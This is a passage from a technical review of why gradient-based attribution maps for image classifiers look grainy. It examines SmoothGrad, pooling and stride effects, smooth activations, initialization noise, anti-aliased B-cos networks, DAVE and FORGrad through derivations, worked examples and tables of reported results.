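$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla f)^2\big]\propto\int\omega^2\,S_f(\omega)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\,d\omega$$

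where $S_f(\omega)$ is the power of the classifier's output at $\omega$ cycles per unit of pixel value. This too is a band-pass filter, and doubling the noise halves the frequency at its centre. The paper concludes that maps made with different noise levels can contradict each other, because each shows a different band.

The derivation contains an error, however. It treats the average of the squared gradients as if the gradients had been smoothed first and squared afterwards. For a single wave $\sin(kx)$, the correct average is

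$$\frac{k^2}{2}\Big(1+\cos(2kx)\,e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

As the noise grows, this approaches $k^2/2$ rather than zero, so squaring first removes the low-pass filter. The table compares a slow pixel that contributes $\sin x$ with a fast one that contributes $\sin(10x)$, both at $x=0$. Each cell gives the slow pixel's score first.

| Noise $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared, published formula | SmoothGrad-Squared, correct average |
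|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 100 | 1 and 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 and 6.1 | 0.98 and 13.5 | 0.99 and 56.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 and 0.11 | 0.84 and 0.000002 | 0.92 and 50 |

Plain SmoothGrad ranks the two pixels inconsistently here, putting the fast pixel first until the noise reaches about 0.22 and the slow pixel first after that. The correct squared average keeps the fast pixel far ahead throughout.

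In the paper's examples, SmoothGrad-Squared maps of ResNet-50 change visibly with the noise level, but the published formula cannot explain this. One possible cause is that noise moves a pixel from a flat part of the function to a steep one. Another is that heavily noised photographs no longer resemble the training images. The paper's remedy is to average the squared maps over a range of noise levels, so that no single level determines the ranking.

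The analysis above concerns function frequency. The linear classifier with chessboard weights has the same gradient at every noisy copy of the image, so SmoothGrad leaves the chessboard pattern unchanged. The paper notes that a feature with high function frequency need not look fine-grained in the image. It adds that high function frequency and fine-grained appearance tend to occur together in practice, but the evidence is a set of example maps.

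Blurring the finished map directly removes its high spatial frequencies. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared this with SmoothGrad on grids of several images, where a good map should highlight the image that contains the chosen class. For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, blurring located the right image significantly better than SmoothGrad, except for gradient × input on ResNet18. Blurring also takes far less computation. The test only measures whether the map highlights the right image, so it cannot show whether blurring removed correct detail within that image.

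### What sampling adds

SmoothGrad estimates its average from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so some of the grain in its maps is sampling error. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, avoid most of this error by calculating expected derivatives layer by layer. A linear layer has the same derivative for every noisy copy, so they need to smooth only the non-linear parts, which they hold responsible for shattering.

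Averaging more samples does not remove all the noise from a SmoothGrad map. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that some remains even at the method's theoretical limit, and traces part of it to the random noise added to the input, which pushes some pixels outside their valid range. If values run from 0 to 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, a white pixel is out of range in half of the copies and a pixel at 0.9 in about a quarter. The network was not trained on such values.

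At that limit, however, the map is the exact gradient of the noise-averaged classifier. Any remaining grain is a property of that function, and to call it noise is to assume that it is irrelevant to the decision.

### From function frequency to map frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues tried to prove that a network with sharper transitions should have a grainier gradient map. Their theorem is that the high-frequency tails of the classifier's function and its gradient map decay together for data such as photographs, in which neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The proof has four steps.

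1. They write the trained network as a weighted sum of similarities between the image and the training images. A function called the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of very wide networks, supplies the similarities.
2. They replace this kernel with the Laplace kernel, $k=e^{-|x-x'|}$, which behaves similarly for ReLU networks. It has a sharp kink where the two images are equal.
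3. They keep only one training image and follow a row of pixels across both images. Where the two brightness curves cross, the difference between them changes sign.
4. At each crossing the derivative of the kernel jumps from positive to negative. The jump puts high frequencies into the map, and a smoother kernel would not produce it.

The second step introduces the kernel as a measure of distance between whole images, but the third and fourth apply it to each pixel separately, and this choice affects the result. Suppose the row to be explained has the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and every value in the training row is 0.5.

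| How the kernel compares the rows | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel | 0.74 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.74 |
| As a whole, by Euclidean distance | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 |

The first gradient jumps at the crossing. The second is the difference between the two rows multiplied by a constant, so it is as smooth as the images. With more training images, the second gradient becomes a finite weighted sum of such differences, so it is still smooth. The mechanism that produces grain in the proof is therefore absent with the ordinary Laplace kernel.

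Using a single training image is a smaller limitation than it seems. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the tail's decay rate depends on whether jumps exist, not on how many there are. But how grainy a map looks also depends on the number and size of the jumps, which the theorem does not cover.

They also acknowledge that they assume without proof that smooth training images lead to smooth learned features, and that their smoothness condition excludes edges in the photograph. The theorem therefore does not cover fur, text and sharp outlines, although the dispute is largely about whether networks use such detail. It also does not cover the chessboard classifier, because that classifier's weights are not smooth. The chessboard example shows that a grainy map alone is not evidence that a network's function is sharp.

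The better support for the link is experimental. Networks trained with a smoothed ReLU have smoother gradient maps, as the next section discusses. In vision transformers, though, the smoother GELU activation gave slightly rougher maps than ReLU, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### The explanation gap

From the theorem, Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that grain in a raw gradient reflects sharp transitions in the network. In their view, SmoothGrad and similar methods remove the grain by explaining a different, smoother function, which they call a surrogate. They define the explanation gap between the network $f$ and the surrogate $\tilde f$ as

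$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)=\int_{\mathcal X}\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\big\|^2dx$$

where the integral runs over the training data. For SmoothGrad, $\tilde f$ is the noise-averaged classifier.

The concern behind the definition is reasonable. A noise-averaged classifier may give different answers from the original, and a user who sees only the smooth map has no way of knowing. But the gap compares gradients instead of answers, so it inherits the amplification of fast waves. In terms of frequency it becomes

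$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f)\propto\int\omega^2\,\big|\hat f(\omega)-\hat{\tilde f}(\omega)\big|^2d\omega$$

where the hats denote Fourier transforms. A missing wave of a given height counts a million times as much at frequency 1000 as at frequency 1.

The function $\sin x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ illustrates the consequence. In the table below, one surrogate keeps only the slow wave, $\sin x$, and the other keeps only the ripple, $0.01\sin(1000x)$. Both columns give averages over $x$.

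| Surrogate | Squared difference in score | Squared difference in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ | 0.00005 | 50 |
| $0.01\sin(1000x)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first surrogate reproduces the score almost perfectly, while the second loses nearly all of it. Yet the second is a hundred times more faithful as measured by the explanation gap.

Like the difference in Expected Frequency, the gap counts any departure from the raw gradient as unfaithful. Using it to measure faithfulness therefore assumes that the raw gradient is a good guide to which pixels produced the score, which is part of what is in dispute.

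Mehrpanah and colleagues cannot compute the gap for most methods, so they use the change in Expected Frequency instead. They justify this by showing that, as the Laplace kernel becomes very wide or very narrow, both quantities scale in the same way. That argument compares networks of different smoothness, so it does not show that, on one network, the attribution method with the larger change in Expected Frequency also has the larger gap.

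### Whether noise moves the map sideways

SmoothGrad may also blur maps in a way that the wave-by-wave theory leaves out. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that input noise shifts attribution to nearby positions rather than only changing its strength. Averaging the shifted maps then blurs each feature.

For convolutional networks, they argue that the roughness comes from how the layers work. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to one position, so a little noise can move it to a neighbour with almost the same value. Noise can also switch on inactive ReLUs and open new paths for the gradient. In this account, SmoothGrad reduces map frequency partly by spreading scores over the pooling block, so the map could look clean without being more accurate.

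Their measurements come from a weather model that combines convolution and attention layers, not from an image classifier. They computed the gradient of forecast rainfall around Paris with respect to high-altitude wind, on a grid with points about 2.5 kilometres apart. Noise that raised the forecast error by less than 1% moved the centre of the attribution by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or four to six grid points. When the model's own forecasts were fed back in for five steps, the shift reached about 115 kilometres.

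A shift in the map's centre does not prove that individual features moved, because noise that adds faint attribution everywhere would pull the centre towards the middle of the map while every feature stayed in place. Essafouri and colleagues also calculated how to rearrange the clean map into the noisy one with the least total movement, and found attribution moving from some locations to adjacent ones. But this method favours short moves by design, so random changes in attribution strength could produce a similar picture.

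Their alternative to SmoothGrad, WassersteinGrad, averages the positions of peaks as well as their strengths. If one map has a peak at pixel 10 and another at pixel 14, SmoothGrad gives two peaks of half the height, while WassersteinGrad gives one peak near pixel 12. This is an improvement if both peaks are displaced copies of one feature, but if they are separate features, the new peak marks a place neither map highlighted. On the five-step forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757 on a pixel-removal test, with standard errors of about 0.016, so correcting for displacement made no clear difference to that score.

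## Experiments that alter the network

If one kind of layer puts grain into the gradient, replacing it should make the map smoother. Researchers have tried this with pooling layers, activation functions and strided convolutions, which skip positions as they move across the grid. Replacing a layer also changes the function the network computes, so the new map describes a different classifier. A smoother map can identify a cause of the grain, but it doesn't show that the original map was wrong about the original classifier.

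### The backward pass through a 2 by 2 block

Suppose a layer reduces a block with the values 5, 2, 1 and 4 to a single number, and the gradient of the class score with respect to that number is 1. The type of layer determines the gradient at each of the four positions.

| Layer | Top left (5) | Top right (2) | Bottom left (1) | Bottom right (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
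| Average-pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stride 2, one-pixel kernel of weight 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max-pooling and stride both send the gradient to the top left here, but for different reasons. Max-pooling selects the top left because it holds the largest value, so the gradient would move to the bottom right if the 4 there rose to 6. Stride selects the top left of every block in every image, so the gradient forms a regular grid.

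Most strided convolutions have kernels wider than one pixel. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, describes their backward pass as two steps: insert zeros at the skipped positions, then apply the transposed convolution, which spreads each value over the area the kernel covered. For a single row with a three-pixel kernel and stride 2, the forward pass is

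$$y_k=w_{-1}x_{2k-1}+w_0x_{2k}+w_1x_{2k+1}$$

If $g_k$ is the gradient at $y_k$, the gradients at the inputs are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{2k}}=w_0\,g_k,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{2k+1}}=w_1\,g_k+w_{-1}\,g_{k+1}$$

Even positions receive one term and odd positions receive two. If all weights and incoming gradients are 1, the row alternates between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, the positions in each 2×2 block receive 1, 2, 2 and 4. With the same incoming gradients, weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 would give every position in the row a gradient of 1, so a strided convolution leaves a pattern only if its learned weights add up to different totals at even and odd positions.

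The depth of the layer determines how fine the pattern is. A layer that halves the resolution of the full-size image can make the gradient alternate from one pixel to the next. On a 28 by 28 grid deeper in the network, each cell corresponds to 8 pixels, so the same alternation repeats every 16 pixels. Downsampling layers at several depths can therefore add power at several spatial frequencies in the map.

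### Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through ResNet50V2 and VGG16 and computed the slope of its spectrum at every layer. A slope closer to zero means more fine detail. They did this for the trained network, an untrained network with random weights, and a version with average-pooling.

In the trained ResNet, the slope jumped at each downsampling step and stayed roughly constant between them. The untrained ResNet followed nearly the same curve. With average-pooling, the gradients had clearly less high-frequency power, although a little remained at the very highest frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues suspect that stride causes this remainder. They also warn that slopes are comparable only between layers with the same grid size, because the length of the spectrum depends on grid size.

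The ResNet experiment cannot separate the effects of max-pooling and stride, because the average-pooling version replaced both. A standard ResNet50 has only one ordinary max-pooling layer, near the image, and does the rest of its downsampling with stride. VGG16 gives a cleaner test, since its convolutions all have stride 1 and only its max-pooling layers shrink the grid. Fine detail in the gradient again jumped at each max-pooling layer, and average-pooling removed the jump. The trained VGG16's convolutions smoothed the gradient between pooling layers, so its gradient had slightly less fine detail than the untrained network's.

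They also varied the stride of the max-pooling layers in a trained VGG16. A stride of 1, which does not shrink the grid, added less high-frequency power than a stride of 2. Strides of 2 and 4 gave similar results. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 still sends each gradient to a single position, so the all-or-nothing choice seems to matter less than the gaps between the chosen positions. But changing the stride also changes the size of every later grid, and any of those layers may have contributed to the difference.

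Muzellec and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the average-pooling networks or say whether they retrained them after the swap. These networks may therefore have smooth gradients but classify poorly.

Gradients can be grainy without max-pooling. ConvNeXt has no max-pooling layers and downsamples with strided convolutions, yet its gradient maps were also rougher than its perturbation maps.

### What untrained networks can show

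Muzellec and colleagues conclude from the untrained networks that the high frequencies come from the architecture, not from training. The experiment shows that a network can produce a grainy gradient without training, but it does not show that the grain in a trained network is an artefact.

A pattern in a gradient map can come from the architecture and still correctly show which pixels affect the score. Suppose the first layer of a network uses only the top-left pixel of every 2 by 2 block. The gradient is zero at the other three quarters of the pixels, whether or not the network is trained, so the map shows a regular grid. The grid is accurate because changing those pixels cannot affect the score. Average-pooling would remove the grid by making the network use all four pixels in each block.

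Training may have turned meaningless grain into useful grain even though the slopes are similar, because the slope measures how much fine detail a gradient contains but not where that detail lies or which sign it has. For example, one linear classifier could have random weights of +1 and −1, and another could have weights that match the light and dark hairs in a patch of irregular fur. Their gradients can have the same average spectrum, but only the second classifier gives that fur a high score.

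### Smoothing the activation function

Mehrpanah and colleagues changed the activation function instead of the downsampling. They replaced ReLU with SoftPlus:

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x;\beta)=\frac1\beta\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply SoftPlus bends, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. A ReLU has slope 0 at an input of −1 and slope 1 at an input of 1. With $\beta=0.9$, SoftPlus has slopes of 0.29 and 0.71 at those inputs, so a neuron never switches fully on or off.

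They trained small convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette at two image sizes. For each dataset, they varied only $\beta$ and the random seed. Across ten seeds per dataset, the average Expected Frequency rose with $\beta$ on all four datasets, as their theorem predicts.

The table gives Expected Frequency on Imagenette for several attribution methods.

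| Method | ReLU network | SoftPlus network, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 | .202 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .196 |
| Integrated Gradients | .396 | .205 |
| DeepLIFT | .394 | .204 |
| Guided backpropagation | .300 | .202 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .177 |

Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus nearly halved the Expected Frequency of the raw gradient, making it smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad lowered the Expected Frequency by 27% on the ReLU network but by only 3% on the SoftPlus network. On the SoftPlus network, guided backpropagation gave exactly the same value as the raw gradient, probably because Captum's version modifies the backward pass only at ReLU layers, and this network has none.

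Since the architecture stayed the same, downsampling cannot be the only source of grain. This experiment is also better controlled than the pooling swaps, because Mehrpanah and colleagues roughly matched the networks for accuracy, stopping training when validation accuracy reached 80% on Fashion MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on Imagenette. This matches accuracy rather than training time, although they describe it as a comparison at similar training budgets. ReLU networks usually learn faster, so their training would have stopped earlier.

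The limits were also low. Standard networks reach nearly 90% on Imagenette, so the experiment shows only that a network can classify 60% of these images correctly without a very grainy gradient. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the networks with smoother activations had lower validation accuracy, and the link between $\beta$ and grain was less clear. These networks may have been less accurate because fine detail helps with the harder images, or because the standard ways of choosing starting weights suit ReLU better than SoftPlus.

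### Grain that depends on the random start

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can still have different gradients. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this by training 30 copies of each network from different random starting weights. For every photograph, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, then formed a signal-to-noise ratio:

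$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the maps' variation from copy to copy is larger than the part they have in common. The table shows the averages on Imagenette.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
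| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

The ResNet18 copies all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so the differences between their maps do not come from some copies being much worse classifiers. Besides the starting weights, other randomness in training, such as the order of the images, also contributed. When Woerl and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed and varied just this other randomness, the ratio rose only from 0.694 to 0.830.

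LIME uses no gradients, yet its ratio was slightly below 1. Some of this comes from LIME's random sampling, but the copies probably also respond differently to large changes in the image.

A linear example shows how random initial weights can leave noise in a gradient. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training photograph, and the correct score is twice that value. Any two weights that add up to 2 then give the correct score on every photograph. Because the pixels are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. A network that starts with weights of 2 and −2 ends with 3 and −1, while one that starts with −2 and 2 ends with −1 and 3.

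The two networks give every training photograph the same score, but their gradients have opposite patterns. Each gradient is correct for its own network, because brightening only the first pixel raises one score and lowers the other. However, the patterns show how the scores respond to a change that never occurs in the training photographs. The constant corner in the experiment by Kim and colleagues similarly left part of the gradient untrained. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are only approximately equal, so training does constrain the difference between their weights, but only weakly.

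This mechanism probably explains only part of the variation in deep networks. Woerl and colleagues trained many small networks on Fashion MNIST, with 20 copies of each, and the simplest linear ones had by far the highest ratios. Adding either ReLU or max-pooling lowered the ratio sharply. Adding layers also lowered it, while widening them raised it.

Part of the variation is broader than pixel-level grain. In some of their examples, two copies highlighted largely different areas of the same photograph, and one copy's map of a golf ball barely overlapped with the average map. The signal-to-noise ratio does not distinguish these broad differences from changes between neighboring pixels.

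Averaging the maps of 50 copies raises the ratio about sevenfold. Woerl and colleagues recommend this to researchers who use classifiers to study the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. The average can mislead a user who wants to know why one particular network made a decision, because it removes features that only that network uses.

Smooth activations did not make the maps noticeably more reproducible. The VGG19 copies trained on Imagenette used SoftPlus instead of ReLU, and their ratio for the raw gradient was almost the same as ResNet18's. This is weak evidence because the architectures differ, but it suggests that smoother maps are not necessarily more reproducible.

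### Anti-aliased networks for chest X-rays

Stride can also distort the forward pass. If a row of values alternates between 1 and 0, reading every second position gives either all ones or all zeros, depending on the starting position. The alternating pattern becomes a constant, an effect called aliasing. To avoid it, a layer that keeps every second position must first remove any wave with a period shorter than four positions.

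Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, tested this remedy on networks designed to be interpretable. A B-cos layer scales its output by how well the input aligns with the layer's weights. For a given image, the whole network then acts as a single linear transformation $W(x)$, and multiplying its entries by the pixel values gives the attribution map. The maps of standard B-cos networks show a strong grid on chest X-rays. These maps come directly from the network's own computation, so the grid can't have been introduced by a separate attribution method.

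Arya and colleagues replaced the strided convolutions with ordinary ones combined with a filtered downsampling step. They tested two filters, BlurPool, which blurs the feature map before shrinking it, and ASAP, which removes high frequencies from the feature map's Fourier transform. The grid pattern disappeared from their example attribution maps. They then compared the attribution maps with boxes radiologists had drawn around the disease, using a pneumonia dataset (RSNA) and one with 14 kinds of finding (VinBigData). The table gives averages in percent over 15 training runs of ResNet50. The classification score is accuracy for RSNA and mean average precision for VinBigData, which measures how well the network ranks the images for each finding.

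| Dataset | Downsampling | Classification | Overlap with boxes | Positive attribution inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | Stride | 80.5 | 4.7 | 24.1 |
| RSNA | BlurPool | 79.2 | 10.6 | 20.1 |
| RSNA | ASAP | 79.9 | 9.6 | 21.1 |
| VinBigData | Stride | 53.5 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| VinBigData | BlurPool | 47.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| VinBigData | ASAP | 47.6 | 5.2 | 9.9 |

Overlap roughly doubled, which Arya and colleagues present as better localisation, but their measure marks only pixels with at least half the map's maximum value. A few extreme pixels in a grainy map raise this threshold, so most of the box may be left unmarked even if all the attribution lies inside it. A smoother map can therefore score higher just by filling the box more evenly. The share of positive attribution inside the boxes does not depend on this threshold, and it fell on RSNA with both filters. With the larger ConvNeXt-base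 network, both measures improved on RSNA.

The filters also lowered classification performance on VinBigData by almost six points. Fine detail may have helped the original network recognise some findings, or the new layers may have needed different training. The gap shrank to about two points with heavier image augmentation (more random changes to the training images), so much of the loss depends on the training procedure.

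### Patch grids in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no pooling layers between their blocks. The step that cuts an image into patches is mathematically a strided convolution, although Muzellec and colleagues describe these networks as free of stride. In a common design, the kernel is 16 pixels wide and moves 16 pixels at a time, so it reads every pixel exactly once and leaves no gaps to fill with zeros.

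The backward pass can still leave a grid. If $w_c(a,b)$ is the weight of filter $c$ at position $(a,b)$ within a patch, and $g_{p,c}$ is the gradient that reaches that filter's output for patch $p$, the gradient at the pixel is

$$\sum_c g_{p,c}\,w_c(a,b)$$

Each patch receives a mixture of the same filter patterns, and the mixture changes abruptly at patch borders. On an image 224 pixels wide, this can add power at 14 cycles per image width and at multiples of that frequency.

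Smoother activations do not seem to help here. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an Expected Frequency of .248 with GELU and .239 with ReLU, so the large effect of SoftPlus in small convolutional networks does not extend to all architectures.

### Splitting the gradient with DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, change the backward pass and leave the transformer itself as it is. They write each layer as a transformation $L(X)$ that depends on the input $X$ and also acts on it, plus a constant $B$:

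$$F(X)=L(X)X+B$$

In an attention layer, for example, $L(X)$ contains the attention weights, which the layer computes from the same input that it then multiplies by them. The product rule splits the derivative into two parts:

$$DF=L(X)+\big(DL(X)\big)X$$

The first part is the transformation that the layer applied to this input. The second describes how that transformation would change if the input changed. DAVE keeps only the first part, as CP-LRP does when it treats attention weights as constants.

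The difference can be large. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by $1+0.01\sin(1000x)$. The multiplier always stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the second term of the derivative, $10x\cos(1000x)$, swings between about −10 and 10 when $x$ is near 1. The multiplier is therefore the better guide to how the layer produced its output.

This split cannot explain the grain in a plain ReLU network. A ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and this multiplier is constant except at the kink, so the second part is zero almost everywhere and dropping it would leave the gradient unchanged. The split matters in transformers because their attention, normalisation and GELU layers use multipliers that vary continuously with the input.

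Keeping only the first part does not remove the patch grid, so Wróbel and colleagues add an averaging step:

1. Add random noise to the image, then rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and flip it horizontally half the time.
2. Compute the first part of the gradient for the altered image.
3. Undo the rotation, shift and flip on the resulting map.
4. Average 50 such maps and multiply the result by the original image.

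The object moves with the image and returns to its place in the third step. The patch grid stays fixed while the image moves, so undoing the shift puts the grid in a different place each time. A tenth of 224 pixels is more than the width of a patch, so the averaging can spread the grid over all possible positions. The averaging also removes any real difference in how strongly the network responds to pixels at different positions within a patch. Like SmoothGrad, DAVE describes average behaviour over altered images instead of the response to the original image alone.

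To test localisation, Wróbel and colleagues built 500 grids, each with four photographs from different classes, and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the chosen class. A uniform map would score 25%. The four transformers in the table have the same basic size but were trained differently.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
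| Gradient × input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE scored highest on all four networks, while SmoothGrad was barely better than gradient × input, so adding noise alone is not enough to explain DAVE's advantage. Wróbel and colleagues also deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B and tracked how well the class probability held up. DAVE did best on this test too.

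A second localisation test measured the share of positive attribution inside a box around the object. DAVE scored highest on three networks, but on ViT-B Chefer-LRP scored 80.8% and DAVE 78.6%. Chefer-LRP combines attention maps with their gradients and gives each patch a single score, so its maps contain only 196 values before they are enlarged. Since such a coarse map can score as well as DAVE's, these results do not show whether the fine lines inside objects in DAVE's maps are correct.

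Wróbel and colleagues also applied DAVE to two B-cos transformers. One cuts the image directly into patches, and the other first passes it through a few convolutional layers. On the four-photograph test, DAVE raised the first network's score from 79.7% to 84.0% and the second's from 87.7% to 88.4%. The smaller gain on the second network fits the idea that cutting the image directly into patches causes some of the unwanted structure. Even without DAVE, the second network scored higher than the first did with it.

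## Experiments that filter the gradient

Filtering removes the high frequencies from a gradient after backpropagation and leaves the network unchanged. The maps before and after filtering therefore describe the same classifier, which avoids the main weakness of experiments that replace layers. Muzellec and colleagues tested two predictions that should hold if the removed frequencies don't affect the decision. The filtered gradient should predict changes in the score as well as the raw gradient does, and its maps should score at least as well on benchmarks.

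### Predicting the score from a filtered gradient

For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, the gradient predicts a new score of $f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$. Muzellec and colleagues removed all frequencies above a cut-off $\sigma$ from the gradient and measured how far the prediction then missed:

$$\zeta(x,\sigma)=\big|f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)-\varepsilon\cdot\nabla_\sigma f(x)\big|$$

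They divided this error by the error of the unfiltered gradient, so a ratio of 1 means filtering left the error unchanged. The cut-offs ran from 224, which removes nothing, down to 5. As controls, they replaced the gradient with zeros, with a shuffled copy of itself, and with uniform noise between its smallest and largest values. They also tried a smooth two-dimensional bell curve, to check whether any smooth map would work.

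The filtered gradients had errors close to that of the unfiltered gradient, and the controls did worse. The 2023 version of the paper concludes that high frequencies mostly carry non-essential information.

### Analysis: what random changes can measure

The following calculation, which is not from Muzellec and colleagues, gives the error to expect in their test if $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to point in any direction.

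Write $g$ for the raw gradient, a list of $d$ numbers, and split it into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part, $g=g_{\text{low}}+g_{\text{high}}$. Because the network is not linear, even the full gradient misses part of the change in score:

$$R(\varepsilon)=f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)-\varepsilon\cdot g$$

1. A prediction from $g_{\text{low}}$ alone misses by $R(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\cdot g_{\text{high}}$.
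2. The average of the squared error is
$$\mathbb E\big[R^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E\big[R\,(\varepsilon\cdot g_{\text{high}})\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\varepsilon\cdot g_{\text{high}})^2\big]$$
3. If $\varepsilon$ is uniform on a sphere of radius $r$, its squared entries add up to $r^2$, so each averages $r^2/d$. Different entries are uncorrelated. The last term is therefore $(r^2/d)\,\lVert g_{\text{high}}\rVert^2$.
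4. The middle term is zero if $R$ and $\varepsilon\cdot g_{\text{high}}$ are uncorrelated. This holds exactly when $R$ is purely quadratic, because reversing $\varepsilon$ then leaves $R$ unchanged and flips the sign of $\varepsilon\cdot g_{\text{high}}$.

The result is

$$\mathbb E\big[\text{error}^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[R^2\big]+\frac{r^2}{d}\,\lVert g_{\text{high}}\rVert^2$$

The harm the filter does depends only on the squared length, or energy, of the part it removes, not on which frequencies that part contains. The same steps work for any substitute $h$, with $\lVert g-h\rVert^2$ in place of $\lVert g_{\text{high}}\rVert^2$. The table gives this quantity for a grainy gradient with 60% of its energy at high frequencies, assuming that the gradient averages about zero and that its extreme values are ten times its typical size.

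| Substitute for the gradient | Added error, relative to zeros |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 |
| Low frequencies only | 0.6 |
| High frequencies only | 0.4 |
| Zeros | 1 |
| Shuffled gradient | about 2 |
| Uniform noise | about 34 |

Keeping only the high frequencies works better here than keeping only the low ones because the high frequencies hold more energy. Both filtered gradients beat all the controls, and would for any split, because a part of the gradient cannot have more energy than the whole. Beating the controls therefore cannot show that the low frequencies are the informative ones. A filter that removes the low frequencies instead would be a useful extra control.

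The ratio can also be close to 1 because the gradient itself predicts poorly. Suppose the average of $R^2$ is ten times the error that zeros add. In the example above, the errors of the low-frequency gradient, zeros and the noise control are then 3%, 5% and 110% above the raw gradient's. On a plot that includes the noise control, the filtered curve would look almost perfect. This may be why, in the 2023 version, zeros and shuffled gradients were less clearly worse on ConvNeXt for some sizes of $\varepsilon$, while the noise control was still clearly worse.

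About 99% of the energy in a random change is at frequencies above a cut-off of 10 cycles in each direction, because the filter keeps only 21 by 21 of the 50,176 waves. But that energy is spread over so many directions that hardly any of it lines up with the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528 values, so a random change typically moves the score by only 1/388 as much as a change of the same size along the gradient.

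Changes containing only high frequencies can have a much larger effect. Suppose just 1% of the gradient's energy is at high frequencies. In the random test, removing this part adds only 1% as much squared error as replacing the gradient with zeros. Yet a change of the same size along $g_{\text{high}}$ moves the score by a tenth of the maximum, about 39 times as much as a typical random change. The filtered gradient predicts no change in the score. Someone has to search for such a direction, as in the adversarial perturbations covered in a later section. The fine detail in a real photograph is neither random nor chosen this way, so the random test gives little information about how much that detail contributes.

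### How FORGrad works

Muzellec and colleagues turned the filter into a method called FORGrad, short for Fourier Reparation of the Gradients:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels.
2. Take its Fourier transform.
3. Set every coefficient above the cut-off $\sigma^*$ to zero. In the 2023 version, a wave survives only if it has at most $\sigma^*$ cycles in both the horizontal and the vertical direction, so any cut-off of 112 or more leaves a map of 224 by 224 pixels unchanged.
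4. Transform back, and use the result wherever the attribution method would use the raw gradient.

They choose the cut-off separately for each pair of network and attribution method. They compute maps for 1,280 ImageNet validation images at many cut-offs and keep the one with the highest average insertion-minus-deletion score $F$:

$$\sigma^*=\arg\max_\sigma\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F(x_i,\varphi_\sigma)$$

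Here $\varphi_\sigma$ is the attribution method with its gradient filtered at $\sigma$. The fixed cut-off is then applied to 1,280 other images. Filtering adds only 0.11 seconds to computing raw gradients for 100 images.

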